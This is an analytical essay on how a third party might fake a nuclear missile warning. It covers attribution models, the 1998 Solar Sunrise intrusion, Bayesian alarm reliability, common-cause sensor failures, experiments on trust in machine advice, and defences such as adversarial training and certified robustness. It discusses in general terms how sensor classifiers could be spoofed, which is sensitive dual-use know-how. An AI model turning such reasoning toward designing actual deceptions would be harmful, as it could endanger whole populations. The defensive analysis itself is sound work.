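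The example's numbers also greatly overstate how easily a war would start. Costs between 0 and 1 might be reasonable for moving troops or putting bombers on alert. For a nuclear strike on a country that can strike back, almost every leader's cost must be far above *d*. If costs were spread evenly between 0 and 10, which may still be too low a limit, each country would be hawkish about 2% of the time, or 6% if it was sure the other would be hawkish. A false alarm would still triple the danger, but from a much lower level.

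### What happened when people played the game

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested a version of this model with 200 participants at a university in Mexico City. Pairs of players chose between two actions labelled A and B, without being told that one of them was hawkish. If both were peaceful, each earned 95 points. A peaceful player with a hawkish opponent earned only 10. A hawkish player earned 95 points minus a private cost, plus 10 more if the opponent was peaceful. The computer drew each cost at random between 0 and 95. In the model's terms, μ was 10 and *d* was 85, so players who feared a hawkish opponent should have been more likely to act hawkishly themselves.

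Some groups had a third player, who knew one player's cost and sent both players a public message naming one of the two actions. The third player was either a peacemaker, who earned more when both were peaceful, or a provocateur, who wanted hawkish play from the player whose cost he or she knew and peaceful play from the other. Everyone knew the third player's interests. In the first half of the experiment, which had 12 paid rounds, 101 people played without a third player, 46 in groups with a peacemaker and 53 in groups with a provocateur.

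According to the theory, a provocateur should send a hawkish message only about 11% of the time when the known cost is in the right range. In practice, provocateurs did so about half the time, and their choices had no clear connection to the cost they had seen. Their messages therefore contained no useful information, and the players should have ignored them. Instead, players were more hawkish after a hawkish message and more peaceful after a peaceful one. When a message was peaceful, players responded about the same way whether a peacemaker or a provocateur had sent it, with no significant difference between the two.

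Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as a *focal point*, Schelling's term. A message draws both players' attention to one action, each expects the other to choose it, and many players find that reason enough to choose it too. If this is right, a provocation can have an effect without being credible, as long as it is public, so that each side wonders how the other will take it.

But the provocateurs did not cause more conflict overall. Players were hawkish 36.4% of the time without a third party and 33.8% of the time with a provocateur. The difference was not significant, probably because half of the provocateurs' messages were peaceful. Peacemakers reduced hawkish play to 18.5%. Players without a third party were also hawkish less often than the 50% the theory predicts.

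The stakes were tiny, since participants earned about 14 dollars on average, and nobody had to decide whether an attack was real. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people react to provocation even when they have no good reason to, but weak evidence about how a president would respond to a warning from NORAD.

### Solar Sunrise

A forged warning also works only if the victim blames the wrong country, at least for a while. In February 1998 the US military came fairly close to making this mistake. Someone broke into its unclassified computers while the United States was preparing for a possible attack on Iraq and sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. In a memo to field offices, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), the FBI said that the scale and timing of the break-ins had caused major concern at the Department of Defense.

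The intruders had broken into at least 11 military systems by 25 February, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The systems held logistics and administrative data that the military needed to send forces abroad. Investigators found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the intrusion the most organised and systematic cyberattack the Pentagon had seen.

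The culprits were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older teenager in Israel. Finding them took about three weeks. Investigators sought nine court orders to trace the connection through computers in the United States, the Emirates, Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. During the trace, investigators kept the intruders busy with worthless downloads.

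Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) write in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that the Pentagon initially attributed the intrusions to Iraq and that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The documents published by the National Security Archive suggest a strong suspicion more than a settled conclusion. The teenagers do not seem to have been trying to frame Iraq, but they happened to use a route that pointed towards it when Washington was already preparing to fight it. Someone who wanted to frame Iraq could have chosen the same route and the same month on purpose.

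### Hiding behind a more likely suspect

Baliga and colleagues use Solar Sunrise as an example of *misidentification*, in which a country blames the wrong attacker. They distinguish this from *detection failures* and *false alarms*, which correspond to a classifier's false negatives and false positives. Iran failed to detect Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at its nuclear centrifuges, and for more than a year blamed the damage on bad parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In their example of a false alarm, the US Democratic Party reported in 2018 what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but it was a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.

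An induced false alarm combines a false alarm with misidentification. There is no missile attack, but someone has committed a hostile act by forging the signs of one, and the victim blames the wrong country for the missiles it thinks it sees.

In their model, several possible attackers face one defender, who sees evidence of an attack and has to decide whom to punish. The defender gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked. It bases this judgement on technical evidence and on how likely each suspect was to attack in the first place, which depends on how the other suspects behave.

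Suppose that nine out of ten attacks by country Y leave traces pointing to Y, and that one in ten attacks by country X leaves the same traces. If X and Y attack equally often, those traces mean a 90% chance that Y is guilty. If X attacks nine times as often as Y, the same traces mean only a 50% chance. A defender who requires 75% confidence before punishing a suspect would no longer punish Y, so Y can attack more freely. Baliga and colleagues show that, in general, when one suspect becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more.

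This could matter for warning systems. If rivals regularly spy on each other's command networks, each will tend to blame the other for a new intrusion, so a third party that broke in could escape suspicion. A rival that probes its opponent's defences only to gather intelligence may therefore make a third party's forged warning harder to recognise.

Some attackers go further and use a false flag. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics using North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, the countries most worth imitating are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify when they attack. The last trait helps the imitator because if a country's real attacks can usually be clearly traced to it, evidence pointing to it is convincing, and the defender has less reason to suspect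 anyone else.

A third party forging a missile attack would probably imitate the country the victim fears most. Schelling's article mentions a fictional example from Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which bombs from Cairo fall on Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia.

Being a favourite suspect has an advantage, though, because evidence against a country is less convincing once a defender knows that others have a reason to frame it. Baliga and colleagues think the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks traced to China partly because so many others have a reason to route their attacks through Chinese computers.

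In the model, attackers care only about whether they themselves are punished, not about what happens to the country that gets blamed. But the whole purpose of instigating a catalytic war is to get the wrong country punished, so the model probably understates how much an instigator would spend on a good imitation.

### Why better attribution can backfire

A defender who gets better at identifying attackers usually deters more attacks. In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always helps, but better evidence in some cases makes attacks more frequent.

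One of their examples has a single attacker, which they compare to North Korea. A suspicious event, such as traffic from a North Korean server, occurs in three quarters of the cases when it attacks and a quarter of the cases when it does not. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure of an attack. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. The chance that a suspicious event came from an attack is then exactly 50%, and the defender retaliates after two thirds of suspicious events.

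Now the defender discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks. When the code is there, the defender is certain that North Korea attacked. But a suspicious event without the code is now weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have contained it. If North Korea still attacked a quarter of the time, such an event would mean only a 40% chance of an attack, and the defender would not retaliate. North Korea therefore attacks more often, up to a third of the time, which brings the chance back to 50%.

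| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| How often North Korea attacks | 25% | 33% |
| Retaliation after a suspicious event without the code | 67% | 33% |
| Retaliation when the defender finds the code | – | 100% |

This effect could be dangerous in a warning system, because a defender who learns to expect perfect evidence may hesitate over imperfect evidence of a real attack. It could also be reassuring, because the same hesitation can prevent a war when the warning is false. Baliga and colleagues also conclude that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should generally threaten to retaliate more, but may do best to retaliate less after especially ambiguous attacks. A government that followed this advice would be harder to provoke with a forgery.

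However, the model leaves out time pressure. Its defender decides after seeing the evidence, but a government that launches on warning may have to act before most of the evidence arrives. Attribution a month later could still deter a third party that expected punishment, but it would come too late to prevent the launch.

### Who sent it, in ten minutes?

William Lynn, the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally doesn't. A radio signal is harder to trace than a missile but easier to trace than a virus.

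| What the instigator uses | What the victim could learn in about ten minutes | What would usually take longer |
|---|---|---|
| A real missile | Roughly where it came from | Whose it was, if it came from the sea |
| A false radio or radar signal | The transmitter's direction, and perhaps its position | Who was operating it |
| A cyber intrusion | Perhaps that the data are wrong | How the intruder got in, and who it was |

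A transmitter's signal, like a missile's path, can help to show where it came from. If two receivers in different places pick up the signal, each can measure its direction, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. A computer can work this out in seconds. But the receivers have to be in the right places and already switched on, and a narrow beam aimed at one radar might not reach any others. The operator could also switch off the transmitter and drive away. Tracing a false signal to a particular stretch of coast would help to show that it was false, but not necessarily who had sent it.

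Cyber intrusions are the hardest to trace quickly. Investigators have better tools than they had in 1998, and a defender who was already spying on the intruder might recognise the work at once. Without that advantage, investigators would need far more than ten minutes to identify the intruder, who may have broken in months before the alarm, from a computer in a country with no connection to the plot, and left traces pointing to the rival.

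In those ten minutes, a warned government needs to know whether the country that seems to be attacking has really launched anything. That is easier to establish than who caused the warning, which can wait. Schelling suggested in 1960 that after an accident or a third party's mischief, Washington and Moscow might be able to assure each other that neither was treating it as an attack, even if they couldn't yet say what had happened.

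## Would an induced alarm survive the checks and lead to a launch?

Even ten minutes leaves several chances to discover that an attack isn't real. For a forged warning to cause a nuclear launch, the instigator needs all of the following:

1. A sensor or its classifier reports missiles that don't exist.
2. A second kind of sensor seems to confirm the report.
3. The attack looks plausible in size and origin.
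4. Operators believe the report and pass it on.
5. The leader decides to fire before anything lands.

If each of the five steps independently had an even chance, the plan would work 1 time in 32. But success at one step can make the next one easier. Someone who has managed the very hard task of breaking into the computer that combines satellite and radar data can then forge both kinds of report almost as easily as one. An analyst therefore has to estimate the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded.

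A crisis raises the chances of the last three steps together, because it makes an attack look more plausible, operators readier to believe it and leaders readier to act. Suppose, as an invented example, that each step has a 10% chance of success in calm times and 50% in a crisis. All three would then succeed 1 time in 1,000 in calm times and 1 time in 8 in a crisis. Using the average of 30% for each step gives about 1 in 37, which greatly underestimates the chance of success for an instigator who can wait for a crisis.

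American training may strengthen this link. Nuño and Standley write in War on the Rocks that nuclear exercises usually start with political friction and threats, move to a higher alert and end in a nuclear exchange. They add that many crew members don't believe an attack would come without warning. A forged attack at the height of a crisis would look like the one crews have practised for.

The links between steps can also hurt the instigator. A crew that finds one thing wrong with a warning, such as the conflicting missile counts of June 1980, has a reason to doubt the rest.

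### What a single alarm is worth

How far a government should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack, given an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

P(alarm) is the chance of any alarm, true or false. In a hypothetical crisis, the chance of an attack on any one day is 1 in 1,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a natural false alarm on 1 in 10,000 peaceful days. A million such days would include 1,000 attacks, 990 true alarms and about 100 false ones. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack about 91% of the time (990 out of 1,090).

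If an instigator also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an alarm on any given day, that adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the figure falls to about 47%. The table compares this crisis with calm times, when the chance of an attack is 1 in a million.

| Situation | Chance of an induced alarm each day | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | None | 91% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
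| Calm | None | 1% |
| Calm | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

The table rows without spoofing apply to a government that never considered it. The same forgery would leave that government 91% sure of an attack in a crisis but only 1% sure in calm times, so deception is more likely to work in a crisis. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, low tension between the two superpowers was one reason the false alarm of November 1979 met with scepticism from the beginning.

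A government that knows about the instigator is harder to fool but slower to believe a real attack, because its confidence in a true alarm also falls to 47%. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern about the false alarm of 3 June 1980. They noticed "an air of confusion" even after officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Public knowledge of spoofing therefore makes a third party's forgery less convincing, but it also helps a rival that wants people to doubt a real attack.

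Nobody knows the daily chance of a nuclear attack, in a crisis or otherwise, so these percentages only illustrate how the rule works. The false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 days is also open to question. It amounts to about one false alarm every 27 years, whereas Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. If false alarms came that often, even an alarm during a crisis would mean an attack only about 12% of the time. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable only for alarms that have survived the first few minutes of checking.

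### When two sensors share a mistake

Dual phenomenology should make such surviving alarms much rarer. If an infrared satellite and a radar are each wrong 1 time in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 1 time in 100 million. In the calm times of the example, an alarm from one sensor meant an attack 1% of the time, but an alarm from both would mean an attack 99% of the time.

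The rule works well against natural errors because they have different causes in different types of sensor. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive. The object was an old rocket body, so an infrared satellite would have detected no launch.

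If an instigator can deceive both sensors 1 time in 10,000, two agreeing sensors are no better evidence of an attack than one. Engineers call an event that defeats several safeguards at once a *common-cause failure*, and even a small share of such failures greatly reduces the benefit of a second sensor. In the table, each sensor is still wrong 1 time in 10,000, and the last column is for calm times.

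| Share of each sensor's errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong together | Chance that two agreeing sensors mean an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million | 49% |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Shared software, such as a program that matches satellite detections to radar tracks, is one possible common cause. The route that data take also matters. In 1980 the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main American command posts, but every other radar's data went to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts. The false missiles of June 1980 appeared only on the circuit from NORAD, and the direct connections helped officers see that something was wrong. If NORAD's computers had generated a false radar report of land-based missiles, it would have been harder to catch,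 although the satellite data would still have contradicted it.

Shared training data could cause classifiers for different sensors to make the same mistake. Suppose engineers train one classifier for satellite data and another for radar data, and both learn about a new foreign missile from simulations based on the same intelligence estimate. If the estimate is wrong, both classifiers learn its errors, even though the sensors use different physics. Someone who obtained the estimate could design a fake that matched it and fooled both classifiers. How much this would reduce the independence of the two checks is unknown, because no government has published a test of it.

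Adding satellites doesn't add a second kind of evidence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command document that may since have been replaced. Under that document, satellite coverage of a region abroad counted as fully working only if two satellites could see the whole region from different angles. The two angles help to locate a launch and identify the missile, but both satellites detect heat, so a false heat source in the right place could fool both.

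The document also shows that coverage by two kinds of sensor may be incomplete. The command rated a type of sensor "green" if it covered at least 75% of the area from which an attack might come, so radar could be rated green while up to a quarter of that area had no radar confirmation.

Sensors that detect nuclear explosions are another independent check. Nuño and Standley consider them especially useful because only an explosion proves that an attack is nuclear. But that proof comes too late for a leader who wants to launch before the first missile lands.

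### Do people follow the machine?

When the sensors seem to agree, the next check is the crew. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested how readily future officers accept wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, each judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

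In the easier trials, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but it could help a deceiver, because crews know that their warning system has passed a great many tests.

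Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That comparison is doubtful because they counted advice as accepted only if the person switched answers, and their totals seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so there was no reason to switch.

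The members of the public came from a larger experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Its 9,000 participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Training might therefore make operators more likely to follow the machine at first, and less likely only once they had learned a lot.

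*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in an experiment where 135 people played drone operators. Each participant saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot, which had warned participants that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed 58% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, close to chance. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

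The two results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues' 58% counts only cases in which the robot disagreed. The tasks also differed, since the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone players could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory. An operator who can examine the raw sensor data is more like the cadets than is the sergeant in Falcone and colleagues' scenario, who sees only the program's conclusion and so is more like the drone players.

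None of these experiments reproduced the track record of missile warning systems, which are almost always right when they report nothing but have been wrong every time they reported a nuclear attack. That record gives crews good reason to doubt an alarm. They should therefore be less likely than the drone players to believe a forged attack, at least until a crisis makes a real one seem possible.

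### What would the leader do?

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tested the last step with a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the US president and has 15 minutes to respond to incoming missiles. They ran it in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Kütt said at the time that most participants chose an option that escalated the conflict and very few decided not to respond, according to *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a newspaper report reposted by ISPR.

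The way the choice was presented may explain part of this result. Participants had three options. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes a later survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch". Many of those who changed had otherwise picked the strike with the fewest casualties.

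*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports similar effects among 2,957 Americans who considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American troops it would save. People who disliked a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could also come to accept it as the lesser evil compared with one that would kill millions. The participants weren't leaders and didn't have to judge a missile warning, but the study is still a reason not to assume that people will avoid using nuclear weapons whenever they have a choice.

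Officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 before they reached the president. This is good evidence that crews can be careful, but almost no evidence of how a president would respond after hearing that two kinds of sensor agree.

### The dispute over plausibility

Sceptics first point out that physics makes a believable plume or ballistic track very hard to forge from outside. This argument is weaker against an intruder inside the warning computers, who only has to forge data.

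Singer says that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre on their way to the target, can get much closer before sensors detect them and may leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. If real weapons can avoid radar for most of their flight, a missing radar track is weaker evidence that an attack is false, which may make a warning easier to forge. Singer adds that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and leaders had time to reject them.

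The sceptics' second argument is that a country with survivable weapons can afford to wait. Let *P* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the loss from waiting if it is, and *C* the cost of firing at a country that hasn't attacked. Firing at once has the better expected result only if

*P* / (1 − *P*) > *C* / *L*

At 91% confidence, the left side is about 10, so launching is better only if a mistaken launch would be less than ten times as bad as the loss from waiting. At 47%, a mistaken launch would have to be slightly less bad than that loss. For the United States, a mistaken launch at Russia could lead to the country's destruction, whereas if it waited, it would mainly lose some of its land-based missiles. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of those missiles survive a first strike. They also cite an estimate that the United States would have more warheads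 for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Waiting is therefore clearly better for the United States even at 91%, provided that the president reasons this way and expects to be able to give the order later.

The calculation is less reassuring for a country that could lose most of its weapons in the first blow, because *L* is much larger. But such a country can be deceived this way only if it has warning sensors, and North Korea has no long-range ones. China is a more worrying case, because it is moving towards launch on warning with far fewer warheads than the United States, about 600 against 3,700 by Singer's count. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this shift gives false signals more opportunity to cause escalation. China also has less experience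 with false alarms than the United States, which has had decades to learn from its mistakes.

The two sides disagree most about how cautious leaders would be. After the June 1980 alarms, according to Time, US secretary of defense Harold Brown assured President Carter that there was "no chance" the US would take irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Singer expects political leaders to trust their own judgement over a machine's. Falcone and colleagues reply that having the option to fire early puts pressure on a president to use it, since inaction has consequences too. Brown's assurance seems right for ambiguous data, but he was describing random faults, and a forgery would be designed to remove the ambiguity.

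An automated response would remove the leader's caution as a check on launch. Schwartz and Horowitz found that governments may have a reason to want one. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. All three groups provided some, though inconsistent, evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out. A government that automated its response for this reason would have to prevent anyone else from triggering it, which is easier if the system waits for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter did.

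The sceptics have the better case on whether a forgery would lead to a deliberate American launch, but a weaker one on lesser reactions. On 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines soon after the first false report. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the order to prepare it was already being carried out. Brown explained in a memo to Carter, since published by the National Security Archive, that the bombers had to go to a higher alert on any missile warning, however unlikely it turned out to be. An induced alarm would therefore have a good chance of triggering an alert. In a crisis, the other side might see bombers preparing to take off and raise its own alert.

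### Why conventional defences are easier to trigger

The same inequality gives a very different result for a ship under attack. If a $2 million interceptor would save a $2 billion ship, and a miss could hurt nobody else, it would be worth firing at anything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real missile. A defence designed on this basis will fire at many harmless objects.

Military policy reflects this difference. Hayes explains that American commanders abroad wanted warnings of short-range missiles as fast as possible and accepted more false reports in return, while warnings of an attack on North America had to be as free of error as possible. To prevent accidents, operators in peacetime had to take two separate actions to release a report to forces abroad. In a crisis, the site commander could reduce this to one, so a forger would face a weaker check when people were most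 ready to believe an attack.

The same satellites and ground stations served both kinds of warning, so a faked satellite detection could appear in both. A false report about a short-range missile would normally send troops to shelter or alert a missile defence battery, not start the procedure for a nuclear launch. But Hayes thinks a fault in one warning system could spread to the other because they shared so much equipment.

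Human supervision doesn't always correct the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake of trusting a system that was wrong, which Horowitz and Kahn link partly to a habit of relying on the automatic settings. An instigator might therefore succeed by deceiving the machine or by frightening the crew into ignoring it.

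A shootdown could create a crisis that makes a forged nuclear warning believable, though it would not normally start a nuclear war by itself. In the Bayesian example, raising the daily chance of attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 raised confidence that an alarm was real from 1% to 91%. But the instigator would have to carry out two deceptions, and investigators might discover the first before the second began.

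## What defences exist, and what does each cost?

Engineers designed most safeguards in warning systems to catch accidents. Someone faking an attack can study those safeguards and look for a way round them, so a defender also needs protections that still work when the opponent knows about them. Most published research on protecting classifiers is civilian, and its methods work much better against some kinds of deception than others.

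### Training and proof

In *adversarial training*, engineers attack their own classifier, label the resulting inputs correctly and add them to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in 2014, one network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. RAND's radar detector also recovered almost completely after researchers retrained it on images with reflectors.

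Adversarial training works best against tricks like the ones used in training. It does little against a decoy such as a real rocket without a warhead, which is not a small change to a harmless event. It also tends to make a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary data. In missile warning, the worst result would be a classifier trained on so many missile-like fakes labelled "harmless" that it began to label real missiles harmless too.

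An adversarially trained classifier can still fail against an attack nobody thought to try. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input, so within that limit it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, the proof is short. Changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by at most ε times the combined size of the weights. A harmless event with score *s* therefore can't reach the alarm threshold *t* as long as

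ε < (*t* − *s*) / (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Suppose an event scores −1 and the system raises an alarm at a probability of 70%, or a score of about 0.85. For an image classifier with 10,000 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01, the guarantee holds for changes of up to about 0.018 per input. For a classifier with 40 inputs and an average weight size of 0.16, it holds for changes of up to about 0.29 per input.

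Deep networks need a different method. In *randomised smoothing*, a program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the vote is lopsided enough, no small change could have reversed it. The size of change that the proof covers is at least

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 84%, *R* is about 0.5.

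Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used smoothing on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 71% of the test pictures, the classifier's label was correct and provably stayed correct under any change of total size up to 0.5. A change of that size is small. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a photograph, it alters each by about 0.13% of its range. Later methods may have improved on this result.

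A forger who can produce a false echo or launch a rocket will change the measurements by far more than that. A certificate also protects wrong answers as well as right ones, so a classifier that mistook sunlit clouds for missiles could be provably stable in its mistake. Smoothing costs time, since the program has to classify a great many copies of each input, and the added noise can drown out a faint plume. (Engineers can also let a classifier abstain on unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person.)

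### Checking the track against physics

A physics check is more effective against false radar echoes. Six numbers determine a missile's ballistic path, so a program can calculate the path that best fits the radar's measurements and how far those measurements deviate from it.

If the radar has taken 100 measurements, each a single number, the program finds how far each one falls from the best-fitting ballistic path, divides that miss by the radar's usual error, squares the results and adds them up. For a real missile the total averages 94, which is 100 minus the 6 numbers that define the path, and it exceeds 129 only about 1 time in 100. If a forger's false echoes wander from a true ballistic path by as much as the radar's error, the total averages 188, and a program that rejects anything above 129 will catch about 99 such forgeries in 100.

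The same rule rejects 1 real missile in 100, which is probably an acceptable trade-off. Weapons that manoeuvre are a bigger problem. A hypersonic glide weapon would fail the test as badly as a clumsy forgery, so designers need a separate category with looser rules, and a forger would then imitate weapons in that category. Aircraft and drones follow no fixed path, so an air defence system can check only that a target's speed and turns are possible, a test that a forger can pass much more easily.

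The check does nothing against a real rocket launched as a decoy, and little against an intruder inside the warning computers.

### Several models instead of one

A defender can have separate teams build classifiers for the same data and then compare the classifiers' outputs. An adversarial example designed for one may not fool the others. In the invented figures below, each of three models detects 95% of real attacks and accepts 30% of forgeries, and the models miss real attacks independently of one another.

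| Rule for raising an alarm | Real attacks detected | Forgeries accepted, if the models fail independently | Forgeries accepted, if the same ones fool all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| At least two of three agree | 99% | 22% | 30% |
| All three agree | 86% | 3% | 30% |

Requiring two of the three models to agree improves detection but does little against forgeries. Requiring all three to agree blocks most forgeries but misses about one real attack in seven. Neither rule protects against forgery if the models share the same weaknesses. RAND's results suggest that they often would, since attackers who had to practise on a substitute classifier did almost as well as those with full access. Missile-warning models might also share weaknesses because the teams building them would probably have to share launch data and intelligence estimates.

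### Always and never

Nuclear weapons engineers use the phrase *always/never* to mean that a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never explode otherwise. A warning system should likewise always report a real attack and never report a false one. A stricter threshold for reporting an attack makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack.

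| Threshold | Real attacks missed | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 400 |
| 75 | 20 | 150 |
| 90 | 100 | 40 |
| 97 | 300 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 stops another 110 forgeries but makes the defender miss another 80 attacks. Raising it again to 97 stops only 30 more forgeries and makes the defender miss 200 more attacks, so most of the additional warnings the defender is rejecting by then are real.

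A large attack is harder to miss. At a threshold of 97, the classifier has a 30% chance of missing each missile, but its chance of missing all ten missiles in an attack is under 1 in 100,000 if the misses are independent. A strict threshold therefore mainly raises the risk of missing small attacks, such as one missile aimed at a capital. It could also raise the risk of missing a large attack by a new type of missile that the classifier always gets wrong.

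The table also makes strict thresholds look better than they are, because forgers can adapt. Someone who learns that the threshold is 90 will work on a better forgery, while real missiles will score the same as before.

### Making the system harder to study

A *randomised threshold* makes it harder for an opponent to find out what will set off an alarm. The program might draw a new threshold between 70 and 90 each day instead of keeping it at 80. A test object that scores 80 will then trigger an alarm on half the days, so the opponent learns little from any one attempt.

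But the fixed threshold would always have reported a real missile that scores 85 and rejected a fake that scores 75, whereas the randomised one would get each wrong a quarter of the time. A fake that scores over 90 would get through every day. Randomisation therefore protects against careful mapping, but hardly at all against a forger who can make a strong fake. It might also confuse crews, who could see an alarm for only one of two identical events on successive days.

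Concealing reactions has a similar purpose. Soviet radar crews did this by waiting until the last minute to transmit, and a modern defender can raise an alarm internally without visibly reacting. However, the intruder gets closer in the meantime. Failing to respond visibly to repeated intrusions may also look like weakness, which is partly why NATO sends up fighters that Russia can watch. In a crisis, secrecy can also frighten a rival government, which may assume the other side has gone on alert if it can't tell.

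The most direct way to find weaknesses is to pay people to attack the system. A test team can try decoys, false signals, adversarial examples and intrusions, and can combine them in ways the designers of each safeguard didn't consider. If the team makes 300 independent attempts with one kind of forgery and they all fail, the defender can be about 95% confident that such forgeries succeed less than 1% of the time. This result doesn't cover kinds of forgery the team didn't think of.

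Such tests could themselves cause a false warning. In November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display, so a test team needs a copy of the system with no connection to the real one. A faithful copy is expensive, and the team's report would show anyone who stole it how to deceive the real system. That would be a poor reason to skip the tests, since an opponent could still find the weaknesses without the report.

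### Forces that can wait

Making it unnecessary to fire on warning protects against every kind of forgery. If enough weapons would survive a first strike, a government can wait for an explosion before retaliating, and a false alarm will end when no missiles land. Submarines at sea are the usual example of weapons that would survive.

Missile submarines are very expensive, and few countries have them. They are also harder to communicate with than silos. A government that fears losing contact with its submarines may give their commanders some authority to fire on their own, but a commander could then fire by mistake. Survivable weapons allow a government to wait, but it may still plan to fire early to save its silo missiles, as the United States did. Retiring those missiles would remove that reason to fire early. Supporters of silo missiles reply that an enemy has to use hundreds of warheads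 to destroy them, and that retiring them would give up this advantage.

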